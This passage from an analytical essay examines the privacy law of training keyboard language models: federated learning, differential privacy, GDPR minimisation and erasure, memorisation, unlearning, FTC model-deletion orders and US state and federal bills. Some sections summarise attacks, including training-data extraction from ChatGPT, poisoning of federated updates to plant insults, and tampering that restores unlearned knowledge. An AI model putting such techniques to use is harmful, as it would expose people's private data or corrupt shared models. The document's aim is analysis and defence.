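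Only two of those models also used secure aggregation. This matters because Gboard adds the noise on the server, not on the phone, so the noise does not protect users from the company. The table shows the possible attackers and which safeguard helps against each.

| Possible attacker | What the attacker sees | Does secure aggregation help? | Does noise added by the server help? |
|---|---|---|---|
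| The company running the server | Each phone's update | Yes, it sees only the sum | No, it sees the data before the noise |
| Another phone in the training | Successive versions of the shared model | No | Yes |
| Someone testing the finished keyboard | The suggestions | No | Yes |

For the models without secure aggregation, the company could technically have examined individual updates. A guarantee with a small ρ says nothing about that.

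The loss in accuracy was small because Google could use more phones. Xu and colleagues compared rounds of 500 phones and *z* = 0.54 with rounds of 6,500 phones and *z* = 7. Both settings leave about the same noise in the average, but the larger rounds gave similar or slightly better accuracy in more than three languages, along with much stronger privacy. Some versions of the method failed, however. When the system chose the clipping limit automatically, the German model made no progress in its first 1,000 rounds.

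Privacy also depends on how often each phone takes part. According to Xu and colleagues, McMahan and Thakurta trained a Spanish model with a 24-hour timer on the phones, which left at least 313 rounds between any phone's contributions. Languages with few users have too few phones for such long gaps. With a million phones and 6,500 per round, the gap is at most 153 rounds, which makes strong privacy guarantees hard to reach in 3,000 rounds. Speakers of smaller languages therefore tend to get either weaker privacy or a less accurate keyboard.

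Apple has relied more on local differential privacy, in which the phone adds noise before sending anything. Apple's published overview gives ε = 4 for reports about which emoji people use and ε = 8 for reports about new words, with a daily limit on the number of reports. These reports help Apple count popular items but do not contain model updates. Users do not have to trust Apple with exact data, but each report is so noisy that Apple needs a very large number of them.

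In 2025 Apple described a way to improve its text models without collecting emails. It writes synthetic messages and sends numerical summaries of them to phones whose owners have agreed to share analytics. Each phone compares the summaries with a few recent emails and reports which one is closest, with noise added to the report. Apple learns which synthetic messages resemble real ones and can use them for training or testing. This collects less data than a model update, though the phone still processes the emails.

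### Trusted hardware on servers

A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a processor that runs code and hides the data even from the machine's operator. Zhang and colleagues expected such hardware to play a larger role in Gboard, especially for features based on generative models. In 2025 Google described using it to find words missing from the keyboard's vocabulary. Phones upload encrypted words, which only approved, published code inside the hardware can decrypt. The code releases results with differential privacy.

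This design drops the second premise of the 2017 argument, because people's words leave their phones again. Google can reply that it cannot read them and that outsiders can check which code has access to them. That reply is reasonable under focused collection, since a company hardly possesses text it has no way to decrypt. But under the GDPR, storing and analysing encrypted words on the company's instructions is still processing. The protection also depends on the hardware having no exploitable flaws and on somebody examining the published code.

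Trusted hardware can close the gap in the table above. If the protected code both sums the updates and adds the noise, the company never sees a sum without noise. That arrangement would be stronger than the one Gboard used for most of its models in 2023.

### The regulators' views

Regulators accept that federated learning helps with data minimisation, but they do not consider it enough. A briefing by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) and Spain's data protection authority (AEPD) says the technique "may contribute" to the principle because participants send parameters instead of whole datasets. It describes reconstructing the training data as complicated and likely to recover only a fraction of it. It still asks controllers to assess this risk when they first design the system and to tell people about it.

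A footnote in the briefing qualifies the point about minimisation. Training still processes personal data on the devices, and the technique does not affect how much local data is used.

The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), says in its guidance *Federated learning* that the technique can minimise the personal information a company processes during training. The guidance, which the ICO is reviewing after a change in the law, recommends combining federated learning with other methods, such as secure aggregation and differential privacy. In the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit's *Data protection considerations for implementing federated learning* (2024), a post on a government blog, the ICO proposed a "motivated intruder" test, in which a company asks at each stage of training whether a determined outsider could identify anyone. The ICO also warned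 that differential privacy makes an output anonymous only if the company adds enough noise, and that nobody should assume it has.

Two Swedish healthcare providers used federated learning to predict which heart failure patients would return to hospital. As Valadi and colleagues recount, Sweden's regulator concluded that the local models might contain sensitive information that an attacker could expose, and the providers did not extend the project. The regulator has since become more favourable to such techniques, provided that organisations assess the risks. Hospitals are a harder case than keyboards, because combining updates from only two participants does very little to hide what each one contributed.

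### More people and more intimate data

Critics can object that federated learning lets a company collect less personal data but use more of it. Gboard's training tasks each drew on between 0.8 million and 16.6 million phones. A run of 3,000 rounds with 6,500 phones per round takes 19.5 million training sessions. A company using design A might have needed text from only 10,000 people. Differential privacy encourages companies to involve even more people, because a larger group allows more noise, and so better protection for each person, at the same accuracy.

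Federated learning may also lead companies to train on more intimate data. McMahan and colleagues recommended it specifically for private data that a company would prefer not to upload. Without it, a cautious company might have trained its keyboard model on web pages instead of people's messages.

The objection is largely correct in law. The GDPR's data minimisation rule covers the processing on the phones, and the company is very likely the controller for it, so millions of people's messages count. The objection is weaker on harm. Reading 10,000 people's messages on a server exposes each person to staff, hackers and later reuse of the messages. If millions of phones each contribute a clipped update to a sum that the company sees only after noise is added, the risk to any one owner is small. A proportionality test can take that difference into account.

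The company can also minimise the processing on the phone by limiting training to recent text, capping the number of words used per phone and skipping anything that looks like a password or a medical term. It can also train the model on public web pages first, which Xu and colleagues found saved about 1,000 rounds. At 6,500 phones per round, that is about 6.5 million fewer training sessions on private messages. A company that skipped this step would find it hard to claim that all its training on private messages was necessary.

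### Energy, bias and poisoned updates

Federated learning shifts some of the computing and data transfer needed for training to people's phones. For a model of 2.4 million parameters, each session involves downloading about ten megabytes and uploading the same amount, unless the company compresses the data. Over 19.5 million sessions, that comes to some 370 terabytes. Each phone takes part in only a few sessions, and Google's phones train while charging and on unmetered connections, so the burden on one person is slight. But the ICO warns that the computing required may rule the technique out for very large operations, and a language model with billions of parameters would need far more computing and data transfer than Gboard's.

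Checking a model for bias is harder when nobody can see the training data. A company using design A can count how many sentences come from speakers of a dialect and test the model on them. In design B it cannot directly compare the data on different phones. The EDPS and the AEPD suggest that the server could request statistics about each phone's data and use them to rebalance the training. This would mean collecting more personal data, and the statistics may be sensitive.

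Participants can also sabotage the model, either by feeding false examples into the training on their own device (data poisoning) or by altering the update itself (model poisoning). A group that wanted the keyboard to suggest an insult after a politician's name could try either method. Clipping caps the length of each update, which limits the damage from one phone, but an attacker with thousands of phones would have more influence.

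The usual defence against sabotage is for the server to discard unusual updates. Secure aggregation prevents this, since the server cannot see any single update. The server also cannot easily check that a phone clipped its update, so a modified app could send a much larger one. Unless trusted hardware inspects the updates, the company has to choose between inspecting them to catch saboteurs and hiding them to protect the phones' owners. Discarding unusual updates may also exclude data from people who write in a rare dialect, because their phones may send unusual updates too.

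These problems give a company a good reason to want readable text from some users, but not from all of them. It could ask a few thousand volunteers, chosen to include speakers of different dialects, to share a sample of their messages, with details about their correspondents removed. It could test each version of the model on this sample for bias and sabotage before release, while training continues on the phones.

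## Keeping data, keeping models and deletion

A company that collects readable text, whether from volunteers or from all its customers, must also decide when to delete it. Under the storage limitation principle in Article 5(1)(e) of the GDPR, the company may keep identifiable data only as long as its purposes require. The principle sets no fixed period, but under Recital 39 the controller should set a time limit for deletion or for a regular review. Under the *Digi* ruling, forgetting to delete data is not an excuse. Anonymising the data also satisfies the principle, which covers only data that can identify someone. Controllers may keep data longer for public archives, research or statistics if they apply the safeguards in Article 89.

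### Four things a company may keep

Training can leave a keyboard company with raw text, model updates, checkpoints (copies of the model saved partway through training) and a finished model.

| What the company keeps | What it is for | When the purpose ends |
|---|---|---|
| Raw text (design A) | Training the model and finding its errors | When the company has trained and tested the model |
| One phone's update (design B) | Calculating the average for one round | Once the server has added it to the sum |
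| Checkpoints (designs A and B) | Restarting after a crash or undoing a bad round | Soon after the company releases the finished model |
| Finished model | Suggesting words | When a newer version replaces it |

The company will find raw text the hardest data to delete, because it will always want to train another model. It can state in advance that it keeps text for training future models, but after the Schrems judgment it would be unwise to do so without an end date. Old text may also be less useful than it seems. Biega and Finck cite simulations in which recommendation systems worked well after discarding older data, and note that in 2020 Google began deleting new users' web activity by default after 3 or 18 months. The systems in those simulations predicted tastes rather than words, but a keyboard company could run the same comparison on its own text.

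Checkpoints are easy to overlook. Training a ten-megabyte design B model for 3,000 rounds produces about 30 gigabytes of them, which cost almost nothing to store, but together they reveal every round's average update. The company needs the latest few in case something goes wrong, and has little reason to archive the rest.

Storage limitation applies to the finished model only if the model contains personal data. If it does not, the company may keep the model indefinitely.

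### When a model counts as personal data

Staab and colleagues treat a company's stored data and its trained model as separate targets. An attacker who breaks into the store reads the data directly, whereas one who obtains the model has to infer what it was trained on. That attacker can try to find out whether a particular sentence was in the training data (membership inference) or to recover the sentence itself (extraction).

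The legal test comes from the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), which also covers legitimate interests. Some models fail it by design, such as one tuned on recordings of a person's voice in order to imitate that person. For other models the board refused to give a general answer, because training can leave personal data "absorbed" in the parameters without anyone intending it. A regulator should accept that a model is anonymous only if both of these are insignificant for every person whose data went into the training:

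- the likelihood that someone could extract personal data about that person directly from the model;
- the likelihood that someone could obtain such data by querying the model, on purpose or by accident.

When deciding whether a model is anonymous, the regulator must consider every means that the company or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to identify people, including the cost, time and available technology. A model that only employees can reach qualifies more easily than one that anybody can download. As evidence, the developer can cite its choice of sources, its filters, its use of differential privacy and the results of simulated attacks, though resisting one attack is evidence only about that attack. A developer that cannot document its claim of anonymity may breach the accountability principle.

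A keyboard model is more exposed than its size suggests, because every customer's phone has a copy. Suliman and Leith extracted Gboard's model from the app. A company that distributes such a model must therefore assume that outsiders have the parameters, and cannot rely on restricting queries.

### Hamburg's contrary view

Five months before the opinion, the Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information, in *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024), had argued that large language models do not store personal data at all. The argument has four steps:

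1. A language model splits text into tokens, which are usually shorter than a word. "Mia Müller" becomes "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller".
2. Training records how tokens relate to one another, and does not save the text. That "ller" follows "Mü" more often than "he" does (as in *Mühe*, effort) is a fact about German, not about anyone called Mia Müller.
3. The Court of Justice has found personal data in things that point to a particular person, such as IP addresses, exam answers and vehicle identification numbers. Relations between tokens do not.
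4. Extraction attacks do not change this. They take expertise, the attacker needs the training data to confirm a match, and German criminal law may forbid them, so they are not a reasonably likely means of identification.

It follows that merely storing a model is not processing, that people can demand erasure only of data in a system's inputs and outputs, and that unlawful training does not affect the lawfulness of using the model afterwards. The Danish regulator had taken a similar position in 2023, comparing a model to a statistical report.

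The first two steps would also imply that a letter about Anna's biopsy contains no personal data, since its individual characters concern nobody. If a model can return a true sentence about her, it hardly matters that it holds the sentence as probabilities. The Hamburg Commissioner correctly replied to a similar comparison, with encryption, that no key restores all the training data, but the GDPR protects single sentences as well as whole datasets. The fourth step is stronger, at least as applied to strangers, though the legal test also counts the means available to the controller, and the developer has the model and often the training data.

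Nolte, Finck and Meding (2025), however, argue in *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models* that all such models memorise some training data, so the GDPR can still apply to them after training. Germany's federal data protection commissioner, the BfDI (2025), wrote that language models can reproduce personal information verbatim. The law firm VISCHER takes the middle position that a model contains only the few pieces of personal data that it memorised because they occurred often. In its view, extracting them requires a suitable prompt, and whether anyone is reasonably likely to use one depends on the application. This position fits best with the Court's reasoning in *EDPS v SRB*, where the same data could be personal for one organisation and not for another.

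### How much models memorise

In the best-known extraction experiment, *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues asked ChatGPT to repeat one word forever. After a while it began producing other text, some of it copied from its training data. About $200 worth of queries produced more than 10,000 distinct memorised passages, some with people's contact details. The Hamburg Commissioner objected that this sum leaves out the researchers' expertise, their time and the comparison with nine terabytes of text. The objection is fair when the aim is to prove a match, but someone who obtains a working phone number can use it without knowing where it came from.

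Memorisation is very uneven. Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Memorized Pieces of (Copyrighted) Books from Open-Weight Language Models*, gave models 50 tokens of a book and calculated the probability that they would produce the next 50 exactly. Most models had memorised little of most books, but Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had a better than even chance of reproducing the next 50 tokens for 42% of the first Harry Potter novel. Famous books appear many times on the web, whereas a private message normally appears once, so these figures overstate the risk to a typical keyboard user.

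Models can also memorize only a limited amount. *How Much Do Language Models Memorize?* (Morris and colleagues, 2025) estimates the limit at about 3.6 bits per parameter. The estimate comes from a different type of model, but if it applied to a model the size of Gboard's, that model could hold about one megabyte, or some 200,000 words. That is too little for the messages of millions of people but ample for the sentence about Anna. The EDPB requires the likelihood to be insignificant for every person, so a low average is not enough.

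Courts have begun to consider in copyright cases whether a model contains its training data. In November 2025 a Munich court ruled against OpenAI in a case brought by GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters. The court held that song lyrics OpenAI's models could reproduce were present in their parameters. It was not interpreting the GDPR, but its finding is hard to reconcile with the view that a model holds only fragments of language.

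### What erasure can mean after training

Article 17 of the GDPR gives people the right to make a controller erase their personal data without undue delay. It applies, among other cases, if the controller no longer needs the data, if the person withdraws consent and there is no other legal basis, if the person objects and the controller has no overriding grounds, or if the processing was unlawful. Exceptions include legal claims and research that erasure would seriously impair.

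Deleting stored text is simple once the company has found it. If the model has also memorised the text, the company has three options.

One way to erase text from a model is to remove it from the training set and train again from the beginning. This is the only option that certainly works, but it takes a lot of computation for a large model. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule et al., 2021) proposes a version that takes less. A company could, for example, divide a million examples into 20 parts, train a separate model on each and combine their predictions. To erase one example, it would retrain one model on 50,000 examples, about a twentieth of the work. But each model learns from less data, and a phone would have to run all 20.

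Another option is approximate unlearning. The company continues training the existing model, but adjusts the parameters to increase the error on the text to be forgotten. At the same time, it trains normally on other text so that the model keeps its general ability.

The company can also filter the model's outputs without changing the model. A filter could stop a keyboard from suggesting a certain surname after "biopsy", but the list of blocked phrases would itself contain personal data and be stored on every phone. Under the Hamburg thesis, a filter could be enough. The Council's proposed rule for sensitive data that a developer cannot remove relies on the same idea. The EDPB considers output filters and attempts to suppress data after training useful safeguards, but notes that output measures may be ineffective against someone with direct access to the model.

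### How well models forget

Approximate unlearning has performed poorly in tests. *MUSE*, a 2025 conference paper by Shi and colleagues, tested eight methods of removing news articles or the Harry Potter books from models with seven billion parameters. Most methods reduced word-for-word repetition, but only one avoided serious privacy leakage. With the others, an attacker could still tell what the model had once learned. The methods also tended to damage the model's general ability and handled successive requests poorly, which matters for a company that would receive such requests from millions of users.

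A second problem is that compressing a model by storing its parameters less precisely can restore knowledge it was supposed to have lost. Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues reported in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2025) that, with unlearning methods designed to preserve a model's other abilities, models retained on average 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to lose, and 83% after compression to four bits per parameter. These methods change the parameters so little that rounding can undo the change. This matters for keyboards because companies often compress models to run on phones.

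Further training can also bring knowledge back. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che and colleagues (2025) undid leading unlearning methods with 16 or fewer steps of additional training. The methods were meant to remove dangerous scientific knowledge, which is spread over many documents, so removing one person's address might be easier. Still, the evidence so far suggests that these methods mostly hide information rather than delete it. That may be adequate for a model that stays on a company's servers, but it does little to support a claim that a model on customers' phones is anonymous.

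### A user of design B deletes the keyboard

Suppose the company has trained its shared model for a hundred rounds, and one owner's phone took part in the first. If the owner then deletes the keyboard, that normally removes the saved text and the phone's copy of the model, and the phone can do no further training. The company is not notified, however, so an owner who wants erasure on the server has to ask for it.

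If the company followed the design, it discarded the owner's update after the first round and kept only the shared model. To remove the owner's influence exactly, it would have to go back to the model from before the first round and repeat all hundred rounds without that phone. Many of the other phones will have deleted the text they used, and repeating the training would mean processing thousands of people's messages again to remove one person's influence.

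Subtracting the owner's update from the finished model gives the wrong answer, though it looks easier, because later rounds change the update's effect. Suppose a parameter starts at 0 and, in each round, the other phones move it halfway from its current value to 1. If the owner's update adds 0.08 in the first round only, the parameter is 0.58 after one round and 0.79 after two. Without the owner's update, it would be 0.75 after two rounds, but subtracting 0.08 from 0.79 gives 0.71.

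| After round | Value with the owner | Value without the owner | Trace of the owner | Error after subtracting 0.08 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.580 | 0.500 | 0.080 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.790 | 0.750 | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| 3 | 0.895 | 0.875 | 0.020 | 0.060 |

Each later round starts from a model that the owner has already influenced, so the trace changes. By the third round, subtracting the update leaves the parameter three times further from the correct value than leaving it unchanged. In this example, the trace almost disappears long before round 100. Real networks behave less predictably, and a rare phrase may persist.

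With secure aggregation, the company could not subtract the update anyway, because it never saw it. Storing every phone's update under a name in case of a later request would mean holding more personal data in order to be able to erase it. Article 11 of the GDPR does not require a controller to keep identifying information solely to comply with the regulation. If the controller can show that it cannot identify the person, the right to erasure does not apply unless the person supplies information that makes identification possible.

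The company can therefore probably refuse to retrain if the original training was lawful, because withdrawing consent does not make past training unlawful. The company should still be able to show that nobody can retrieve the owner's words from the model. Differential privacy would make this much easier.

### When the training was unlawful

A company is more likely to have to retrain a model if it had no legal basis for processing the data. According to the EDPB, regulators can then fine the company, suspend the processing or order the company to erase the unlawful part of the dataset. If partial erasure is impossible, they can order it to erase the whole dataset or the model, provided this is proportionate. They may weigh the risks to people, the seriousness of the breach, the amount of data, what is technically and financially feasible, and whether retraining would remedy the breach.

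Design B leaves regulators with fewer choices, because the server holds only the model, with no dataset to erase. A company that trained on phones without a legal basis might have to discard everything the phones contributed. It would lose less if it had kept the starting model, trained on public web pages, and could resume training from there on phones whose owners agree.

The opinion separates three situations:

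- The developer goes on using a model that contains personal data. This is not automatically unlawful, but an order to delete the data also prevents their later use. If the developer relies on legitimate interests to run the model, the unlawful training counts against it in the balancing test.
- Another company uses a model that contains personal data. A phone maker that buys the keyboard model, for example, must check where the training data came from and whether a regulator or court has found a breach. The greater the risk to the people in the data, the more thorough the check has to be.
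- The developer anonymises the model before anyone uses it. The GDPR then no longer applies to running the model, so the earlier breach does not make its use unlawful. Regulators can still act against the training itself, and they need not accept a bare claim of anonymity.

In the last situation, a company could benefit from breaking the law. It could train a keyboard model on messages without permission, make sure that the model memorises none of them, and keep the better keyboard. Only a sanction for the training could prevent this. Italy has a stricter rule that bars anyone from using data processed in breach of data protection law, but it is not clear that the rule covers an anonymous model made from such data.

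### American orders to delete models

The FTC has ordered several companies to destroy models, whether or not the models contained personal data. *FTC Sanctions WW International for exploiting children's personal data* traces the practice to the Cambridge Analytica case, which involved a consultancy that gathered data from Facebook users. Haislmaier and Sudentas (2021) thought the order against Everalbum was the first to require a company to delete intellectual property developed with improperly obtained data.

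Everalbum ran Ever, a photo storage app. The FTC alleged that the company had promised not to apply face recognition unless users chose it, but had switched the feature on automatically for everyone outside three US states and the European Union. The FTC also alleged that it had kept the photos of people who had deactivated their accounts. Everalbum neither admitted nor denied the allegations. The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* required it to delete those photos within 30 days and, within 90 days, any models or algorithms developed "in whole or in part" using biometric information collected from Ever's users. The company had to confirm each deletion in a statement sworn under penalty of perjury. It could keep material that the law required it to preserve, such as evidence in pending litigation.

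Under the words "in whole or in part", a company cannot defend itself by arguing that most of the training data were lawful. A company using design B might be able to argue that the word "collected" does not apply to the text, because it collected only updates. An order against such a company would have to cover data that its software used on people's phones.

The WW case concerned Kurbo, a weight loss app that Weight Watchers marketed to children as young as eight. According to the FTC (2022), hundreds of users who signed up as over 13 later changed their birth dates to show they were younger but kept their access. The company kept children's data indefinitely unless a parent asked for deletion. The settlement also limited retention to one year after a child last uses the app, whereas the GDPR sets no fixed period.

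| Company | Main allegation | Deletion of models | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everalbum, 2021 | Face recognition without consent | Yes | None |
| WW and Kurbo, 2022 | Children's data without parental consent | Yes | $1.5 million |
| Amazon's Ring, 2023 | Staff had nearly unlimited access to sensitive home videos | Yes, if derived from videos it reviewed unlawfully | $5.8 million |
| Disney, 2025 | Breach of the children's privacy rule | No | $10 million |
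| OkCupid and Match, 2026 | Sharing users' photos with an AI company | No | None |

The Ring terms come from *FTC Finds Amazon Ring Cameras Responsible for “Egregious Violations of Users’ Privacy”* (2023) by EPIC, a privacy group. EPIC also lists Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain that used face recognition on its customers, among the companies that had to delete models.

The FTC has since become more reluctant to order the deletion of data and algorithms. *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies* (Hughes and Whitford, 2026) reports that Commissioner Mark Meador, speaking on the day the FTC announced the OkCupid settlement, described such deletion as among "the more extreme measures", though still available. The agency still orders the deletion of data alone. In June 2026 it ordered an education technology company to delete unnecessary data after a breach affecting more than 10 million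 people, according to *FTC Orders Education Tech Company To Strengthen Security After Student Data Breach* (Mealey's, 2026).

The OkCupid case still ended in deletion. In 2014 the dating site gave 3 million users' photos to Clarifai, which used them to train face recognition models. The FTC did not accuse Clarifai of wrongdoing. According to Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026), Clarifai certified in April that it had deleted the photos, and it told the office of Democratic congresswoman Lori Trahan that it had also deleted the models. It did not say how many models there were or how long it had used them. Twelve years after the transfer, the models had probably lost much of their commercial value.

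### Is deleting a model disproportionate?

The cost of a deletion order depends on what the company spent building the model, which may have little to do with the harm. Suppose one company spends $50 million on a general assistant and takes 0.1% of its training text from keyboard users without permission. Another spends $100,000 on a small model trained entirely on stolen messages. Deleting the model costs the first company 500 times as much, though the second behaved worse. Deletion also wastes the lawful data used in training and takes a working product away from customers. If the model memorised nothing, deleting it does not restore anyone's privacy.

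The argument for ordering a company to delete a model is that deletion removes what the company gained from its misconduct. The World Privacy Forum, a research group, compared letting a company keep such a model to letting it keep the proceeds of improper conduct. Rohit Chopra, then an FTC commissioner, wrote that Everalbum had to "forfeit the fruits of its deception". This argument applies whether or not the model has memorised personal data.

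The argument for ordering deletion is especially persuasive in the United States, where the FTC often has no other sanction. It could not impose a penalty for the violations alleged against OkCupid, so a settlement without deletion mainly obliged the company not to mislead people again. European regulators can fine a company up to 4% of its worldwide turnover, which can take away the profit without deleting the model. They need a further reason to order deletion, such as personal data that the company cannot otherwise remove.

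Everalbum's later history suggests that a company can survive a deletion order. It shut down its Ever app in September 2020, before the FTC announced the case, and renamed itself Paravision. In a 2022 compliance report, Paravision stated that it had made the required deletions and that the face recognition technology it was selling had not been trained on Ever users' data. The case is weaker evidence about companies that must delete their only model.

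For a narrow product, deletion is usually proportionate. The keyboard company can train a replacement on the phones of people who agree, and can compare it with the old model only until the old one is deleted. If a small share of a general assistant's training data was used unlawfully, a regulator could set a deadline for retraining without that data and let the company run the old model until then. This would remove the company's unlawful gain without interrupting its customers' service.

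## American minimisation rules after 2012

The FTC can order a company to destroy a model only if the company broke some rule in building it. State law now usually limits what a keyboard company in the United States can collect, because Congress never enacted the focused collection principle of 2012. Twenty-two states had general consumer privacy laws by June 2026, and Louisiana and Vermont have since enacted their own (Quinlan, 2026, *Federal privacy law highly unlikely in 2026*).

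Nearly all of these laws contain a duty of data minimisation, which takes one of two forms. Notice-based rules let a company collect whatever is necessary for the purposes it has disclosed, while need-based rules let it collect only what is necessary for the product or service the consumer asked for.

### One clause in a privacy policy

Suppose the company in design A adds a clause to its privacy policy saying that it uses what people type "to develop AI". Under a notice-based rule, a regulator has to ask what developing AI requires. The company can argue that it needs all the messages, because a general-purpose model can learn something from almost any text. Under a need-based rule, the regulator asks what the keyboard needs to suggest words, which it can do with a model stored on the phone. The clause doesn't change that answer, because users did not install the keyboard to develop AI.

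A notice-based rule still forbids some collection. Passwords and card numbers are not useful for training a language model, so they are not relevant even to a purpose as broad as developing AI. A company whose policy mentions only word suggestions could not upload its customers' contacts to train a chatbot, though it could avoid this limit by rewriting the policy before collecting them.

The GDPR's minimisation principle also ties data to purposes the controller chooses, but "to develop AI" would probably fail the purpose limitation rule before the question of necessity arose. American notice-based laws mostly borrowed the principle's wording without the other limits that apply in Europe.

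### State laws

Most state laws are notice-based. Virginia's 2021 law limits collection to what is "adequate, relevant, and reasonably necessary" for the purposes disclosed to the consumer, and many states copied it. *Testimony of Caitriona Fitzgerald* (2026) traces the model to a draft that technology companies wrote for Washington State. It failed there in 2019, and a lobbyist then took a similar bill to Virginia. Fitzgerald is deputy director of the privacy group EPIC, which opposes these laws. Utah and Iowa passed laws with no minimisation duty.

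Maryland has the clearest need-based law. Under it, a company may collect only data that are "reasonably necessary and proportionate" to provide or maintain a product or service that the consumer has specifically requested. Sensitive data must be strictly necessary for that purpose. The company in design A could argue that training "maintains" the keyboard. This argument is plausible for correcting errors, weaker for improving a model that already works acceptably, and not credible for training a general assistant.

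Maryland's law limits collection by need, but a separate rule allows later processing that is compatible with disclosed purposes. A company that needs to hold its customers' personal dictionaries in order to back them up therefore has more freedom to train on them afterwards. The collection limit also has no exception for consent. On a strict reading, the company could not collect messages even from volunteers who wanted to help improve its keyboard, unless it could present its testing programme as a service they had requested.

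California's law falls between the two types. Under the statute, collection must be "reasonably necessary and proportionate" to the purposes for which the company collected the data, or to another disclosed purpose that is compatible with the context. Those words alone would leave the company free to choose its purposes. But the state's privacy regulator added a regulation under which the purposes must also match the consumer's reasonable expectations. The expectations depend on five factors:

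- the consumer's relationship with the company;
- the type, nature and amount of the data;
- where the company got the data;
- how specific, explicit and prominent its disclosures were;
- how obvious it is to the consumer that other firms are involved.

A clause about AI deep in a privacy policy therefore counts for little, though a clear on-screen message counts for more. In an example from the regulation that resembles the keyboard case, people who use a cloud storage service expect the company to store their files, but that expectation is only weakly linked to developing an unrelated facial recognition service. Training a general assistant on typed messages looks much the same. Improving next-word suggestions is closer to what owners expect, but the company must still consider the minimum data it needs, the possible harm and the available safeguards. All three considerations favour design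 B over design A. If a purpose fails the test, the company has to ask for consent.

### Three federal bills

Two failed bills would have made need-based minimisation a national requirement. The American Data Privacy and Protection Act (ADPPA) of 2022 would have limited collecting, processing and transferring data to what was "reasonably necessary and proportionate" to provide or maintain a requested product or service, or to achieve one of a list of permitted purposes. Maryland based its minimisation standard on this wording.

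The list would have allowed a company to use data that it had already collected lawfully to improve the product "for which such data was collected". The keyboard company could therefore have trained its next-word model on text that it already had to hold for some other reason, but it could not have uploaded messages solely to train on them, or used them for an unrelated assistant.

The House Energy and Commerce Committee approved the ADPPA by 53 votes to 2, but the full House never voted on it. David Saunders, a privacy lawyer, told Quinlan that some past efforts failed because lawmakers from California and other states did not want a federal law to override their own. The American Privacy Rights Act (APRA) of 2024 used a similar need-based standard, "necessary, proportionate, and limited". A subcommittee approved it in May 2024, but the effort collapsed before the full committee voted, according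 to Brookings' *Springtime in Washington means it's time for another round*.

House Republicans returned to the notice-based model in April 2026 with the *Securing and Establishing Consumer Uniform Rights and Enforcement over Data Act* (SECURE Data Act, H.R. 8413). Section 3(a) limits collection to what is "adequate, relevant, and reasonably necessary" for each purpose disclosed to the consumer. Security Boulevard's *Hey Rocky, Watch Me Pull a Rabbit Out of My Hat* (2026) calls this duty narrower than California's. Under section 3(b), a company needs consent to process data for a purpose that is neither reasonably necessary for nor compatible with a disclosed purpose.

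A company that lists "to develop AI" in its notice satisfies both provisions, but it may not need to, because under section 11(b) nothing in the bill restricts a company's ability to collect, use or keep personal data to "conduct internal research to develop, improve, or repair a product, service, or technology". The ADPPA's exemption covered only the product for which the company had collected the data, but this one covers any product. Read literally, it also removes the bill's consent requirement for sensitive data, so a company could train on messages about people's illnesses without anyone's consent. The bill does not define "internal research", and a court might decide that a model shipped to millions of phones no longer counts.

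Many state laws have a similar exemption, but Virginia's requires processing under it to be proportionate and limited to what is necessary. Section 11 of the SECURE Data Act has no such condition.

| Law or bill | Operative words | Is "to develop AI" in the notice enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Virginia and most other states | "adequate, relevant, and reasonably necessary" for disclosed purposes | Yes |
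| California | "reasonably necessary and proportionate" to purposes that consumers would reasonably expect | Not by itself |
| Maryland | "reasonably necessary and proportionate" to a requested product or service | No |
| ADPPA, 2022 | "reasonably necessary and proportionate" to a requested product or service, or a permitted purpose | No |
| APRA, 2024 | "necessary, proportionate, and limited" to a requested product or service, or a permitted purpose | No |
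| SECURE Data Act, 2026 | "adequate, relevant, and reasonably necessary" for disclosed purposes | Yes |

Section 15 of the SECURE Data Act would stop states from enforcing any law that "relates to the provisions of this Act". Zweifel-Keegan and Botero, in *SECURE Data Act*, expected this to displace state consumer privacy laws, data broker registries and possibly some sector-specific laws. For Maryland's residents, a limit based on notice would replace one based on need.

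The override may also cover companies that the act's duties do not. The act would apply to companies that collect and process the data of more than 200,000 consumers a year and have at least $25 million in revenue, with a lower threshold for those that earn much of their revenue by selling data. Section 15 does not mention these thresholds. Read literally, it would override state laws for a keyboard company that had 150,000 users and sold no data, even though the act's own duties would not apply to that company.

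### Collecting and processing on a phone

How these laws apply to designs B and C depends on the meaning of "collect" and "process". The SECURE Data Act defines processing as any operation on personal data, including collection, use, storage and analysis, but it does not define collection. Virginia's law does the same. In ordinary language, a company has not collected text that stays on its customer's phone, so section 3(a) would limit only the model updates in design B.

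The bill covers information "linked or reasonably linkable" to an identifiable person, so an update that arrives with a device number is personal data. It excludes deidentified data, which nobody can reasonably link to a person or that person's device. The sum of thousands of updates, protected by secure aggregation, would probably count as deidentified.

Training on the phone is processing, and the company probably determines its purpose and means, so the company would be the controller under the bill, as under the GDPR. Section 3(b) would then apply, but the company would again only have to disclose a purpose that covers the training.

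California defines collection much more widely, as "buying, renting, gathering, obtaining, receiving, or accessing" personal information by any means. A regulator could argue that the company accesses messages when its code reads them on the phone, much as the EDPB argues under the ePrivacy Directive. The company would reply that it obtains only an update. The ADPPA defined collection similarly widely, and its definition of processing included directing an operation on data as well as carrying one out. Design B fits that definition of processing well, so the need-based limit would have covered the training on the phone.

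A need-based rule is awkward for design B because neither its update nor design A's text is strictly necessary to provide the service the owner requested. Maryland's regulator could distinguish the two designs by accepting that some training helps maintain a keyboard, then asking whether the amount of data is proportionate. But a company could not be sure of the answer in advance.

Design C passes a need-based test more easily, because personalisation that the owner has switched on is plainly necessary for the service. The SECURE Data Act would not restrict a company's ability to provide a product that a consumer specifically requested, and would not apply to a company that collected no personal data. A version of APRA excluded data under an individual's sole control on a device, as long as no company processed or transferred them.

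### State rules that name AI training

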